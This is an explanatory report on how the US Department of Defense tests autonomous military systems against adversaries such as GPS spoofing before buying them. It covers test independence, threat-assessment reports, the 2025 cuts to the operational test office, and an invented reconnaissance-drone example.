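# How governments test autonomous systems before buying them, and how they revise assumptions about adversaries such as sensor spoofing

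## What a government tests before it buys an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine, usually uncrewed, that can choose actions without a person directing each one. Drones, robotic vehicles and uncrewed boats can all qualify. Before a government buys such a machine for military use, it tests whether the machine does its job while an opponent interferes. The real opponent doesn't take part in the test, so officials have to decide in advance what that opponent can do.

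The United States publishes many of its rules for testing autonomous systems, most of them through the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025). The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, defines autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and treats artificial intelligence as one way to carry out that task. The distinction affects testing because a tester can score an image classifier on accuracy alone, but has to judge an autonomous system by how its sensors, software and hardware work together on a mission.

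### Satellite navigation, jamming and spoofing

Many uncrewed systems rely on satellite navigation, which inexpensive equipment can disturb. The American network, the Global Positioning System (GPS), has 31 satellites about 20,200 kilometres up, according to *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, an explainer from NIST, the US measurement agency. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and constantly broadcasts the time and its position. The receiver records when a signal arrives, calculates how long it travelled and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. A signal from a satellite directly overhead takes about 67 thousandths of a second to arrive.

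The distance to one satellite places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. Three distances would be enough to fix a point near the ground if the receiver's clock were perfect, but a clock error of a millionth of a second shifts every distance by about 300 metres. The receiver therefore needs at least four satellites to solve for its clock error together with its three coordinates. Because it calculates its position from arrival times, anyone who can change the apparent arrival times can change the calculated position.

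Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise so that the receiver loses them, while spoofing feeds the receiver false signals that it accepts as real. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction in a guide for pilots, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), and warns that the effects of spoofing can start late and last after the false signal has stopped. (GNSS is the general term for GPS and its foreign counterparts.) According to Bombardier's *Global Navigation Satellite System spoofing*, written for operators of the company's jets, jamming makes the position data invalid, whereas the flight computer keeps using a spoofed position as valid. Users therefore get less warning of spoofing. They can't always tell the two apart easily, because a spoofer that only partly captures a receiver produces much the same effects as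 a jammer, according to Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026).

Groups without a state's support can also jam or spoof GPS. The Aviation Cyber Initiative's *Best Practices for Airport GPS Disruption Resiliency* puts the cost of a jamming capability below $100 and of a spoofing capability below $1,000, though these prices are for disrupting civil equipment. According to an official's briefing in the FAA's *GPS Interference*, the attacks are cheap because the signals are very weak, they carry no encryption or authentication, and most devices accept any signal they receive. Military receivers can also use encrypted signals, which are much harder to counterfeit. The FAA (2016) has traced some accidental spoofing to badly installed re-radiators, which pick up GPS signals and transmit them again.

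### What changes when nobody is aboard

OPSGROUP's *New GPS spoofing incident shows how it works* describes how a crew kept false GPS signals from corrupting their navigation display. Their business jet was at 47,000 feet over the eastern Mediterranean when it received signals that put it at Beirut airport. The crew had already switched off the GPS sensors, so the display correctly showed the aircraft over Larnaca in Cyprus. Had they left the sensors on, it would have shown the aircraft at Beirut. With a subtler false signal, the flight computer would have tended to suggest a right turn to return to a track that the aircraft had never left.

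Pilots can catch such an error by comparing their satellite position with ground radio beacons, which the FAA tells them to do routinely, or by looking at a compass, a map or the coastline. On an uncrewed aircraft, designers have to build in that comparison beforehand, and testers have to show that it works. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, when a machine acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

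A remote operator restores only part of the protection that a pilot aboard would provide. The operator's map usually plots the drone at the position its own receiver reports, so a convincing false position looks normal to the operator too. Pilots aboard are also an imperfect safeguard. The FAA guide lists mistrust of instruments and delayed or wrong responses to alerts among the effects of interference on pilots.

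The guidebook analyses an autonomous system as a loop of four steps (observe, orient, decide and act) and warns that a fault in one step can grow as it passes through the others. Spoofing causes a fault in the first step. Suppose a false signal makes a drone's receiver report a position two kilometres west of the true one. The software places the drone at that position on its internal map, decides that it has strayed, and turns it east. The motors carry out the turn correctly. A tester who examined only the steering software would find no fault, so the test has to expose the whole machine to the false signal.

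Machine learning makes test results harder to extend beyond the conditions of the test. In conventional software, engineers write the decision rules by hand, and a tester can read them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, notes that learned models take their logic from patterns in training data and often depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to predict. The manual focuses on supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples. It leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so a buyer of a drone that relies on either has less official guidance.

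### Developmental and operational tests

A developmental test takes place during development and shows whether the system meets its specification and where it fails. An operational test puts the system in the hands of representative users, in realistic conditions, and shows whether it does its job. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how the United States divides the work. Contractors and the government both conduct developmental tests, before initial production or deployment. The government conducts operational tests, before full-rate production or deployment. (It also conducts live-fire tests, which examine how well equipment survives attack and how lethal it is.)

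The legal definition of operational testing, quoted in AcqNotes' *Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)*, a reference page for acquisition staff, requires a field test under realistic combat conditions to judge whether equipment is suitable for use "by typical military users". The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) is stricter. It requires testing before full-rate production with equipment representative of what the factory will deliver, trained operators, and the threats the system is expected to face. The manufacturer's employees may take part only to the extent that they would support the system in real operations, which prevents company experts from giving it extra help during the trial.

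A hypothetical example shows why a buyer wants both developmental and operational tests. An army is considering a reconnaissance drone that picks its own route over an area and reports the coordinates of the vehicles it finds. In a developmental test, engineers place the drone in a shielded room and strengthen a false satellite signal step by step until the receiver accepts it. They learn where the design fails, and they can still change it. In an operational test, soldiers use the drone to find twelve vehicles in an afternoon while a team playing the opponent turns on a spoofer without warning. The drone might pass in the shielded room and fail in the field because its spoofing alert appears on a screen that nobody can watch while driving.

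The rules encourage testers to share data between developmental and operational testing, so that they can use a flight during development to answer some operational questions early. According to GAO, the Secretary of Defense ordered the department in a November 2025 memorandum to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year.

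### From intelligence estimate to purchase

Analysts' beliefs about an opponent influence a purchase through a series of steps, each handled by different people. The intelligence estimate informs the adversary model, which informs the requirement, which in turn informs the test conditions. The test results then inform the decision to buy.

Intelligence agencies are responsible for estimating the threats a system will face. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.86* (2020) requires acquisition programs to use intelligence in every phase and to plan against the threat projected for at least ten years after the system is first ready for use. For a drone that enters service in 2028, analysts therefore have to forecast the jammers and spoofers of 2038, and nobody can check that forecast when the government signs the contract.

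The adversary model is the written description of what an opponent is assumed to be able to do to one system. Each statement in it is a threat assumption, such as the distance at which a spoofing transmitter operates. In US practice the nearest equivalent is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report. The military services and other defense components write these reports, and, according to AcqNotes, the Defense Intelligence Agency validates those for the largest programs.

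The requirement states how well the system must perform against that opponent, and responsibility for approving requirements has just changed. For two decades a joint body of senior officers, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, reviewed requirements from across the armed forces. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) told the council to stop validating the services' own requirement documents, as far as the law permits, and made each service responsible for its own. *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* (Bertuca, 2026) reported that the replacement framework was in force by January. The change is meant to speed up the process, but fewer outsiders now see whether a service has turned an alarming threat estimate into a lenient requirement. Under an older safeguard in the 2020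 instruction, the invitation to bidders must translate requirements into engineering specifications that exceed the threat, so that the design has some margin.

The program office, the government team that manages the purchase, turns requirements into test conditions through a test and evaluation master plan. The Defense Acquisition University's page *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)* describes the threat assessment as the basis for scoping a realistic test environment. A working group that includes the intelligence community drafts the plan under the program's chief developmental tester. Senior Pentagon test officials approve it for programs on their oversight list, and the military service approves it for the rest. Because real enemy equipment is scarce, tests often use threat surrogates, which are equipment or software that stands in for it. The 2020 instruction requires officials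 to validate and accredit surrogates for operational tests, confirming that they portray the threat accurately.

An operational test agency in the military service plans each operational test, runs it and writes the report. An acquisition official known as the milestone decision authority decides whether to make the purchase. For programs on the oversight list, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must report to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress before the purchase. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the director gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the equipment is effective and suitable for combat. In judging adequacy, the director can object that the simulated opponent was too weak.

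### A pass against the assumed opponent

The invented reconnaissance drone can go through the whole chain with every owner doing careful work.

| Link | The invented drone |
|---|---|
| Intelligence estimate | The opponent carries spoofing transmitters on trucks and keeps them well behind the front |
| Adversary model | No spoofing transmitter comes closer than 20 km |
| Requirement | With a margin for safety, the drone must report its position to within 100 m when a transmitter is 15 km away |
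| Test condition | 40 flights with a threat surrogate at 15 km; at least 36 must meet the requirement |
| Result | 38 flights meet it: a pass |
| Purchase | The army orders 500 drones |

A year later the opponent mounts transmitters of the same power on small aircraft and flies them to within 5 kilometres. A radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance, so at a third of the test distance it arrives nine times as strong as any signal in the test. The invented drone's receiver accepts the false signal, and the drone reports vehicles two kilometres from their actual positions without warning its users.

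The test measured whether the drone works against a transmitter at 15 kilometres, but the army took the result to mean that it works against spoofing in general. Nobody had miscounted the flights or misread the requirement, and more flights at the same distance would not have helped. With 38 successes in 40 flights, the true success rate plausibly lies between about 83 and 99 percent; with 380 in 400, it lies between about 92 and 97 percent. The larger test would have made the army more confident without showing how the drone performs against a transmitter at 5 kilometres.

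Testers can also overestimate an adversary. If the army had assumed a transmitter at 1 kilometre, it might have rejected a useful drone or paid for a heavier antenna that shortened every flight. This mistake is harder to discover because no incident in the field reveals it.

Testers can partly remedy a wrong assumption by testing beyond it and by testing again after delivery. DAU's guidance on master plans calls for tests that reach at least the limits of the expected mission and, for some systems, go beyond normal operating limits. In the invented example, if the engineers had moved the surrogate closer than 15 kilometres until the drone failed, perhaps at 8 kilometres, the army would have known how much error in its assumption the drone could tolerate. After delivery, DoD Instruction 5000.98 provides for follow-on operational tests when new threats emerge, and for more frequent tests where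 the opponent's electronic methods change quickly.

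## Who runs the tests and how independent they are

The hypothetical drone passed a test that careful people had designed around a wrong assumption. The result would have been even less trustworthy if the testers had stood to gain from a pass, because whoever runs a test influences how strong the simulated opponent is, which flights count and what the report leaves out. A government can leave these choices to the seller, the program office or a separate agency, and it can also require the agency to report to the legislature.

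| Who tests | Who pays | Who sees the raw data | Who can delay the purchase | Pressure on the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | The seller, which recovers the cost in its price | The seller; the buyer sees what the contract allows | The buyer, if it doubts the results | A failure can lose the sale |
| Program office | The program's own budget | The program office and usually the seller | The program office and the official who approves the purchase | The office answers for cost and schedule |
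| Separate agency in the armed forces | The military service that wants the system | The agency and the program office | The approving official, on the agency's advice | Commanders who want the system also control the agency's budget |
| Separate agency that reports to the legislature | The legislature, through the agency's own budget | The agency; legislators see its report | The agency, if the law requires its report before the purchase; the legislature, by withholding money | Ministers can cut its staff or replace its head |

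A buyer may miss a bad result if it can't see the raw data. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented drone runs the spoofing test itself and flies 60 times. The drone meets the requirement on 46 flights, or 77 percent, when the army wants 90 percent. The manufacturer then excludes 20 flights, 12 of them failures, blaming faulty test equipment. Its report shows 38 successes in 40 flights, or 95 percent. Some of the exclusions may be honest, because transmitters and cameras do break, but the army can't tell from the report alone. It needs the log of every flight to check what broke and when the manufacturer decided to exclude the flight.

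Sellers' tests are still useful. The manufacturer knows the design, can start before a prototype is complete and can repair a fault overnight, while an outside team has to learn the machine first. The United States therefore uses all four arrangements, at different stages of the same purchase. (A buyer can also run a contest in which competing drones face the same jamming.)

### The American testers and their powers

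Each large American service has its own operational test agency. GAO lists the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force's operational test center. These agencies are separate from the program offices but belong to the service buying the equipment. Under Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, the services and other defense components plan, fund, carry out and report on operational tests of their own systems. An Army agency that fails an Army drone therefore disappoints people in the same service that funds its future tests.

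Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 as a check from outside the military services. The Senate approved it 91 to 5 after the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a critic of recent changes to the Director's office. The president nominates the Director and the Senate confirms the choice (MeriTalk, *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*). Congress added live-fire testing to the job in 1986, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armored vehicle's performance, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

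The Director mostly supervises tests that others run. Under the instruction, the Director chooses which programs go on an oversight list, monitors and reviews their operational tests, reports on them independently, and makes recommendations about test budgets. For a listed program, the Director can slow a purchase by refusing to approve the test plan or by holding back the report required before the decision to buy. The Director cannot veto the purchase itself, so the milestone decision authority can buy a system that the Director considers ineffective, but Congress will know the Director's opinion.

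Developmental tests get less outside review. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the test strategy for some of the largest programs. For the other programs under developmental oversight, the Under Secretary analyses the data and advises the official who makes the decision.

### What the December 2024 rules add

The Department of Defense issued Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.101 on 9 December 2024. The instruction covers all the department's routes for buying equipment, including secret programs. It encourages test agencies to reuse data from the manufacturer's tests, provided they first write down how they will decide which data are good enough. They must also recheck accepted data if later hardware or software changes could have affected them. A test agency following these rules could still use the manufacturer's 60 flights, but it would have set its own criteria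 for excluding a flight before the first one took off. The agency has to fill any remaining gaps with its own operational test.

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 applies the instruction to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Under it, the program manager must give testers access to the training data and the technical specifications of the AI models. Testers also help shape the purchase contract so that it gives them enough access to the developer's computing environment, trained models and training methods to check the developer's performance results. They keep some test data hidden from the developer. Much of the testers' access depends on a contract that the program office negotiates, so testers who join after it is signed may find that the government never bought the rights they need.

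The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, or generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A drone that uses either technique still needs an operational test under Instruction 5000.98, but its program office can argue that the manual's rules on data access and hidden test data don't apply.

The boundary is hard to draw inside a single machine. Suppose the invented drone recognises vehicles with a model trained on labelled photographs and steers with software trained by reinforcement learning. The manual covers the recognition model but has no procedure for the steering software, which would turn the drone in response to a false position. The manual also isn't entirely consistent, since it tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which it defines in terms of generated content. A separate Department of Defense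 document, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), offers guidance for the earlier, developmental stage.

The manual is an internal rule of the department, so the department can change or waive it without asking Congress. The Director approves exceptions for systems on the oversight list. The Director's position and duties, however, are set by federal statute. This difference became more important in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". The strategy sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It doesn't mention Manual 5000.101, but the wording is broad enough to cover it. The strategy also calls for deploying the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. Many of those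 are generative models, for which the manual has no procedures.

The manual was still in force in the summer of 2026. In July, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed it with its original date and no amendments, alongside the four companion manuals issued the same day. The department's instruction *DoWI 3600.03*, dated 15 July 2026, still requires testing under Instruction 5000.98 and two of those companion manuals.

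Revisions planned for the second half of the year could affect the manual, which takes part of its authority from Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the department 90 days to update that directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range and standard test methods for national security AI, as ARI's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* describes. The Pentagon had separately planned to revise its test policies by the end of 2026. A new directive wouldn't automatically cancel the manual, but anyone relying on the 2024 text can check it against the current list.

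### The 2025 cuts to the Director's office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the cut by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. According to the memorandum, the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. He put Carroll Quade, a Navy test official, in charge.

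GAO counted the office's authorized civilian positions before and after the order:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

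Other sources give different staffing figures for the office before the order. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), also drawing on GAO's work, gives 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Depending on the starting figure, the order cut the civilian side by 63 to 76 percent. GAO's table shows that the office had lost 44 positions by January 2026. Of these, 22 were in air and land warfare, the areas most likely to cover drones and ground robots.

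The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had held between 237 and 266 in each of the four previous fiscal years. Staff cuts explain only part of the drop, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office removed some programs because testing had finished or the services had cancelled or merged them, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the office had about four programs per civilian position in January 2026, compared with two or three before the order.

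Action officers, who follow individual programs, told GAO they had taken on more programs, some in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months and had less secure space for classified work. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare among the gaps in expertise. That field includes jamming and spoofing, so the office has fewer people who could question an assumption such as the invented army's 20-kilometre limit on spoofing transmitters.

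The loss of capacity is much better documented than any effect on the weapons. The warning in GAO's report that troops may receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls comes from the action officers, who know the work well but have an interest in a larger office. Defense News points out that GAO described a risk but did not identify a fielded weapon with a defect that the smaller office had missed. A year is a short time for such a defect to appear, particularly one that shows up only against a capable opponent. GAO also found that the reorganization streamlined some processes.

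Critics object to the reasons for the cuts as well as their size. In October 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office complained that the Pentagon had refused to release the internal review or any analysis behind the savings estimate. Congress later asked for a report on the effects of the reorganization, which the testing office had not delivered by May 2026. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, cited anonymous sources who said that the testing office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield, had helped trigger the cuts. Hegseth's memorandum doesn't mention Golden Dome. Congress responded to the cuts in the 2026 defense act by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the duties set by law.

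On 30 July 2026 the Director's office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has republished them. Defense News reported that an official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build profiles of American weaknesses from such material. That is a reasonable worry about a collection of test failures, but these were the unclassified versions, which Congress had required so that some findings could be public. POGO argues that the law also obliges the Pentagon to post them online. In mid-August many of the files were still available to anyone who knew their web addresses, so the removal hindered ordinary readers more than a determined intelligence service.

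### What independence costs in time

Hegseth defended faster buying in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Soldiers waiting for a better-tested drone fight with older equipment or none. The argument is stronger for systems exposed to jamming and spoofing, because the opponent can change its methods before a long test ends. In the invented example, the opponent moved its transmitters onto aircraft within a year, so an eight-month test would have left the army at most four months of useful service before its assumption failed.

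An army that skips an independent test to save time may discover a fault only after its own soldiers are killed or injured, and by then it may own 500 drones that need repair. Instruction 5000.98 encourages realistic conditions early in a test program because redesign is cheaper and easier at that stage.

Much of the current dispute concerns the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps. The Director's list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programs in February 2026, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend oversight of them. Action officers told GAO that services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but they did not establish that any had done so. Many of the programs may also be too small or too early to need the Director's attention. GAO has asked whether Congress should explicitly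 require the Director to oversee these programs.

Some delays come from poor organisation and would remain without independent testing. In December 2025 GAO found that Pentagon policies for the acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending mostly did not reflect good practice, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. By August 2026 it had not addressed any of them, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. But testers who join early and spend two years helping a program may be reluctant to fail it. An agency can reduce that risk by sharing flights and data with the developer while giving the final evaluation to people who did not advise on the design.

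A buyer can also split the order. The hypothetical army could order 50 drones immediately, let soldiers train with them while a separate agency tests several more against closer transmitters, and order the other 450 after seeing the results. If the agency found the weakness at 5 kilometres, the army would have 50 drones to repair instead of 500. The factory would start more slowly, and each early drone would probably cost more. For a cheap drone facing an opponent that changes quickly, splitting the order seems better than waiting for a full test or buying all 500 based on the seller's figures.

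### How an outsider can judge independence

An agency's title reveals little about its independence. A legislator, journalist or foreign buyer can learn more from these questions:

- Who set the strength and distance of the simulated opponent, and could the tester go beyond them? If the program office fixed both, even an honest tester could only confirm the program office's assumption.
- Who pays for the test, and who can cut the tester's staff? In the United States the services pay for their own operational tests, and the Secretary cut the Director's office by memorandum even though its duties are in statute.
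- Does the contract give the tester every flight log, along with the training data and the model? A summary from the manufacturer leaves the tester dependent on the seller's choices.
- Did the tester write the rules for excluding a flight before the first flight? The number of excluded flights, with a reason for each, should appear in the report.
- How many programs does each specialist cover, and does anyone on the team understand electronic warfare? An agency with full legal powers and no such specialist may approve a weak spoofing test without realising it.
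- Who has waived a test requirement, and for what reason? A public list of waivers would show whether exceptions are rare. If waivers stay secret, an outsider can't assume that a program followed the published rules.
- Can the tester send an unfavourable report to the legislature without the buyer's permission, and can the public read a version of it?
- Has the tester ever reported that a system failed, and what did the buyer do next? A long run of passes may reflect good equipment, so the more telling cases are those in which the tester objected and the government bought the system anyway.

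## Writing down what the adversary can do

In the United States, the VOLT report is the main document an outsider would consult to learn who set the strength and distance of a simulated opponent. The public can read the rules for writing one but not a finished copy, because the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps example reports on classified networks. The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) describes the procedure as optional guidance for program managers.

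### From the first meeting to a validated report

The work starts with a threat steering group made up of the program office, test staff, an intelligence center and the program's acquisition intelligence analyst, who links the program to the intelligence agencies. The group identifies the system's key performance parameters, which are its most critical requirements, and the components and functions needed to meet them. It then picks the relevant threats using the Defense Intelligence Agency's library of threat modules. The VOLT report explains why each chosen module matters to the program.

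The program office for the invented reconnaissance drone might list three critical functions: fixing its own position, recognising vehicles and sending coordinates home. The analysts would then select material on satellite navigation interference for the first, camouflage and decoys for the second, and radio jamming for the third. A mistake in the system description is hard to recover from. If the program office wrote that the drone steers by camera, but forgot to mention that it uses satellite navigation to calculate each vehicle's coordinates, the analysts would have little reason to select anything on spoofing. A 2007 U.S. Army regulation, *Intelligence Support to Capability Development*, makes program managers supply the system description because the quality of the threat analysis depends on it.

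The 2007 regulation also sets out how a steering group turned a draft into a final text. The Army reissued the regulation in 2019, according to GlobalSpec's document history, and the 2007 version covers the VOLT's predecessor, described in AcqNotes' *System Threat Assessment Report (STAR)*. The group produced a draft for comment at one meeting, then settled the comments and resolved discrepancies at another. The validating authority then received the final draft and a table showing how the group had handled each comment, and issued a validation memorandum if no threat issue remained open. From the table, the validator could see any objection the group had rejected, such as one from a tester who thought an assumed distance was too generous.

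Outside the biggest programs, the service or agency buying the system validates its own VOLT report, according to AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) Report*. A program normally counts as one of the biggest if it is expected to cost more than $525 million for development and testing, or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. A hypothetical order of 500 drones at $100,000 each would cost $50 million, which is below both thresholds, so the army buying the drones would also approve the official description of their opponent.

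The analyst who does much of the drafting isn't fully independent either. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2025), analysts in a program office take direction from the program manager, as engineers and contracting staff do. An analyst who sits with the engineers learns which threats would hurt the design, but the manager directing that analyst has to find the money if the threat turns out worse than expected. The instruction requires analysts to report biased analysis through their chain of command and an ombuds office. It also requires operational testers, users and counterintelligence staff to take part in the threat analysis, which makes it harder to quietly understate the threat. RAND's *Improving Intelligence Support to the Future Warfighter* nevertheless identified disincentives to seeking threat-informed analysis in Air Force acquisition. The cost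 of a redesign seems likely to be one of them.

### Which programs need a VOLT report

Public accounts differ slightly on which programs need a VOLT report. According to AcqNotes, programs in all three of the Pentagon's main size categories need one unless the official who approves the purchase waives it. If a program is on the operational test director's oversight list, the director must also agree to the waiver. Under the Department of Defense's 2021 guidebook, the requirement depends on the purchasing route. Programs on the main route for major equipment need their own report, as does any program on the oversight list. Programs on the faster middle-tier or urgent routes can have one if the intelligence agencies can produce it.

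Under the guidebook's version of the rule, the roughly 95 middle-tier programs that were not on the oversight list in February 2026 were not automatically required to have their own threat assessments. When the list is cut, the director therefore watches fewer programs, and a fast-track program that leaves the list can also lose the requirement for its own assessment.

Programs without their own report have several substitutes. Similar systems can share one VOLT report if they have comparable performance, a common concept of use and a similar timetable. A program office can also submit a formal request for intelligence on a specific question. The guidebook encourages this even when the answer may be slow, because the requests show agencies where demand for intelligence exceeds supply. The office's own analyst can also write a tailored assessment from finished intelligence, open sources and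 unfinished reporting. Nobody validates such an assessment, but according to the guidebook it is often better than having no threat intelligence.

That is a fair judgment for a cheap drone that the army needs soon. Four pages on local spoofers that an analyst wrote this month could be more useful than a validated report that arrives after the contract. The risk with a report shared across a whole family of small drones is different: it might correctly list spoofing as a threat but not give the distance at which this drone will encounter it.

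Validated reports are scarce largely because they take a lot of intelligence resources to produce. Agencies need enough spies, sensors and analysts looking at the right things, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, and a small drone program competes for them with aircraft and missile programs. The related policy documents are also out of date. Both the Air Force instruction and the Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), the policy behind the ten-year threat forecast, refer to the old joint requirements system. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows that this system was replaced on 15 January 2026 and lists no new version of the 2020 policy.

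### Critical intelligence parameters

A VOLT report describes the capabilities an adversary has or is likely to acquire. The 2021 guidebook defines a critical intelligence parameter as a threat capability or threshold at which a foreign system may compromise the mission effectiveness of a US system. If the adversary's capability passes that threshold, the parameter is breached, and the program manager must convene a board to consider changes.

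The Department of the Air Force wants these parameters to be specific, covering the quantity and type of foreign equipment, its technical performance and how the opponent is expected to use it. Its examples include armour thickness and radar cross-section, which measures how visible an object is to radar. For a spoofer, the equivalents would be power, distance and the number of transmitters.

Air Force staff write the parameters soon after they set the key performance parameters, and intelligence centers then watch for developments that approach them. The centers are supposed to forecast a breach early enough for the program to adjust beforehand. Under the instruction, continuous monitoring depends on resources, so a parameter on file may not be monitored continuously.

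The early date is a problem because nobody has yet measured where the system fails. Suppose developmental tests later show that the invented drone fails once a 1-watt spoofer comes within 6 kilometres. The program could then replace its original guess with "a 1-watt transmitter within 6 kilometres". But a 4-watt transmitter at 10 kilometres would not breach that parameter, even though it produces a stronger signal at the drone than a 1-watt one at 6. A better parameter would state the signal strength at the drone and list several combinations of power and distance that produce it.

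Whoever writes the parameter also decides how easily it is breached. The Air Force instruction gives the job jointly to the requirement's sponsor and the system's developer. Under the Army's 2007 regulation, program managers developed and approved the parameters in coordination with intelligence staff. These people know the design best, but they also have to deal with the consequences of a breach, and they could avoid those by setting the threshold far beyond anything the opponent might build. A tester can check for this by measuring where the system fails and comparing the result with the parameter.

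### A template for one threat assumption

The earlier assumption about the invented drone, that no spoofing transmitter comes closer than 20 kilometres, specified only a distance. Suppose the army replaces it with a complete entry, version 1, which assumes one 1-watt ground transmitter, at least 10 kilometres away, producing a sudden false position. The template below has eleven fields, and everything in the right-hand column is invented.

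| Field | What to record | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The effect the opponent wants | Make the drone report vehicles in the wrong place |
| Equipment | The type of device and what carries it | A spoofing transmitter on the ground |
| Power | Watts in the direction of the drone, with the antenna's effect included | 1 watt |
| Distance | The closest the device comes to the drone | 10 km |
| Number | How many devices work at once | One |
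| Knowledge | What the opponent knows about the system | The public GPS signal format; nothing about the drone's software |
| Access | What the opponent can reach | The drone's receiver, by radio; no captured drone, supplier or data link |
| Skill | What the operators can make the equipment do | A sudden jump to a false position; no gradual drift |
| Date | When the capability is expected and how long the entry should hold | In use now; no change expected before 2038 |
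| Source | The evidence for each value | Power: one captured transmitter. Distance: observation of one exercise |
| Confidence | How far the evidence supports each value | Power: moderate. Distance: low |

The fields follow the Pentagon's definition of a threat. Its 2020 policy defines a threat by an adversary's intention and capability, and the 2021 guidebook adds opportunity. An opponent who has a powerful spoofer but can't bring it near the drone has the capability without the opportunity. Recording distance and access separately from the spoofer's power lets an analyst update only those fields when the opponent finds a new way to get close.

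Each assumption about the adversary should be specific enough for an observation to contradict it. "No transmitter closer than 10 kilometres" is more useful than "the opponent can spoof GPS" because finding a transmitter at 4 kilometres would disprove it, while almost no discovery would disprove the broader claim.

Power needs particular care because the figure on a transmitter's label leaves out the antenna's effect. An antenna that concentrates the signal tenfold makes a 1-watt transmitter as strong as a 10-watt one in the chosen direction. Version 1's figure of 1 watt includes the antenna's effect, and from 10 kilometres away that signal would reach the drone far more strongly than the satellites' signals. The number of transmitters affects the choice of defence, because an antenna that can suppress interference from only one direction could handle version 1 but fail against two transmitters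 on different sides.

The most generous part of the assumption is in the skill field, where it is easy to miss. When a false signal moves the drone's reported position two kilometres in one second, simple software can reject the new position because a drone with a top speed of 30 metres a second could not have travelled that far. An opponent who shifts the position by 1 metre a second would pass the same check and put the drone 600 metres off after ten minutes. This method is harder because the false signal has to line up closely with the real one before it starts to drift. A drone that passes a test against version 1 may therefore have passed because of a check that a more skilled opponent can avoid.

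The adversary's knowledge and access change once the drone is in use. With 500 drones flying near the front, some will crash on the wrong side of it, and the opponent's engineers can take the receiver and software apart. An entry such as "Nothing about the drone's software" might be correct on the day of purchase and wrong within weeks of the first loss. Recording the adversary's knowledge carefully also matters because small, well-chosen changes to the input can deceive a machine learning component, according to the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems. An opponent with a copy of the drone's recognition model could take its time searching for such changes.

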